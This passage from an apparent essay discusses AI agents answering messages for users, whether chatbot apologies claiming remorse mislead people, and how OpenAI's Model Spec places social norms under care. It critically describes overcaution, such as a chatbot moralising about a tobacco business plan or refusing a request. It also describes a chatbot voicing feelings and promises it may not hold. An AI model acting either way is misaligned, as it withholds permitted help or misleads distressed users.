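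Here the agent should show him Ann's message in full and let him answer it. Reading it takes time, but he owed her that anyway. If he is on a long flight, the agent could tell Ann that it is his assistant and that he will see her message when he lands. It can safely answer a friend who asks what time they are meeting on Saturday, because she only wants to know the time. If agents answered every message, Ann's agent might thank his agent for its sympathy, and the two old friends could go through a bereavement without hearing from each other.

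### Apologies from the chatbot itself

Everything so far concerns messages that people send to each other. Chatbots also apologise and thank on their own account. Suppose the chatbot puts the wrong day for the funeral in the note, the man points this out, and it replies that it is so sorry for the mistake. Some philosophers argue that such a reply is not an apology at all:

1. A morally serious apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and helps to repair trust.
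2. Only someone who can mean the words, and can answer morally for what they did, is able to do this.
3. Chatbots produce apologies because people say such things, and there are reasons to doubt that chatbots can mean them or answer for anything.
4. So their apologies have the form of an apology without being one.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which people who think some AI systems may be moral agents will reject. A milder objection is that a chatbot's "sorry" could work like a shop assistant's "sorry about the wait". She may feel no remorse either, but nobody accuses her of fraud, because customers understand the phrase as a formula.

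Whether a chatbot's apology misleads depends on how much it adds to the correction. "Sorry, the funeral is on Thursday" corrects the error and deceives nobody. "I feel terrible about this and will be more careful" claims a feeling and makes a promise, and a distressed user might believe both. A designer who accepts the argument would keep the correction and drop the remorse. Similarly, "Thanks, I've changed the date" usefully confirms that the chatbot registered the user's correction, but it is hard to see what favour the user has done the chatbot. Reinecke and Earp, who assume that AI systems will not be sentient in the foreseeable future, also ask how anyone could benefit one.

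These habits might affect the human convention. Someone who hears fifty fluent apologies a week from a machine may take a friend's apology less seriously, or may listen harder for signs that the friend means it. I know of no study that settles this.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that how a chatbot should treat its users depends on its role. In one of their examples, a user says that he is lonely, depressed and has nobody to talk to, and the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. This reply would seem like a malfunction in a mental health app, but it might be a sensible, if perhaps unwelcome, limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser.

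Earp and colleagues do not think designers can simply copy the norms of the matching human role. An AI companion probably has no experiences and never gets tired, so listening at three in the morning is no sacrifice for it. People who get used to this may develop unrealistic expectations of their friends. Reinecke and Earp ask whether people will start to expect others to behave more like AI. The duty of attentiveness would then become more demanding, and a friend who was asleep would seem to have let them down. The company behind the chatbot is also a third party to every conversation, in what Earp and colleagues call a layered relationship. If the wrong date made the man miss the funeral, he could reasonably want an apology from the company, which can at least take responsibility for what it sells.

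Most of this is still a plan for research. Reinecke and Earp propose asking people how far an AI friend, tutor or assistant should serve each of the four functions, then testing whether the answers predict how a second group judges an AI's behaviour. Until someone runs these studies for many roles and countries, designers are guessing which human conventions users want an AI to follow.

### From reflecting well on OpenAI to acting with care

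OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has issued eight versions since May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the latest two. The place of social norms in the document has changed a good deal across these versions.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the 2024 draft's three broad objectives. The instruction to "respect social norms and applicable law" came under the objective to "reflect well on OpenAI", which made a model's bad manners chiefly a problem for the company's reputation. Another objective was to benefit humanity, and under it models were to consider harms to a broad range of stakeholders, who could have included someone like Ann.

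By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". The company still wanted to prevent serious harm to users or others, but a bland condolence note is not serious harm. OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March 2026. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and models should not pursue it on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a model that begins with the ethics of tobacco breaks the rules. By the same reasoning, a model should not respond to the request about Ann with comments on friendship, and it certainly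 should not decline.

The revision of 29 October 2026 rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to judge well when instructions don't cover a situation. Following social norms now comes under care. 日本時事新聞 reports a new principle that a model's work affects the user, the people who appear in it, and the people who use or rely on it, and that the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. Ann reads the note and her family appears in it, so the principle covers her more clearly than when the assistant was simply a tool for its user.

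Several other provisions bear on the five answers. If a user asks for help with a task he has said he wants to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, without lecturing, and let him choose between handing over the task and working on it together. In one example, a user who once asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether he means to make an exception, rather than placing the order or refusing. It should presumably do the same for someone who had said he wanted to write his own letters to friends and then asked it to write one. This gives users a mild way to hold themselves to a custom and requires nothing of users who never asked for it.

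In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help him reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what he will decide as his decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email does look easy, since both sender and recipient would probably be better off if it were never sent. A condolence note is harder because the sender saves time at the reader's expense. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI dropped its instruction to "love humanity" along with most of its guidance on style, and doubts that the instruction was ever a matter of style.

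The rule about norms is a default, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) makes clear, and users can override most defaults. The rule would also do only a limited amount to conserve conventions, because a model that follows the norms of the setting follows whatever norms people have at the time. If chatbots helped to make ghostwritten condolences normal, the same rule would then permit them. Similarly, the revised Spec requires explicit permission for side effects that harm other people more than social convention allows, so an agent's freedom to answer Ann could grow as people got used to agents answering.

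The revision is clearer about what a recipient should not learn. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal her pregnancy. OpenAI calls this principle contextual integrity, the name of Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, and it protects the sender. The changes described in these accounts do not settle whether the model should encourage a sender to tell the recipient that it wrote the message, or whose norms count when one of them has friends who use chatbots for condolences and the other does not.

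OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so even a clear rule would be an imperfect guide to what they do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. OpenAI could show the request about Ann to recently bereaved people and ask which of the five answers they would have wanted their friends to get.
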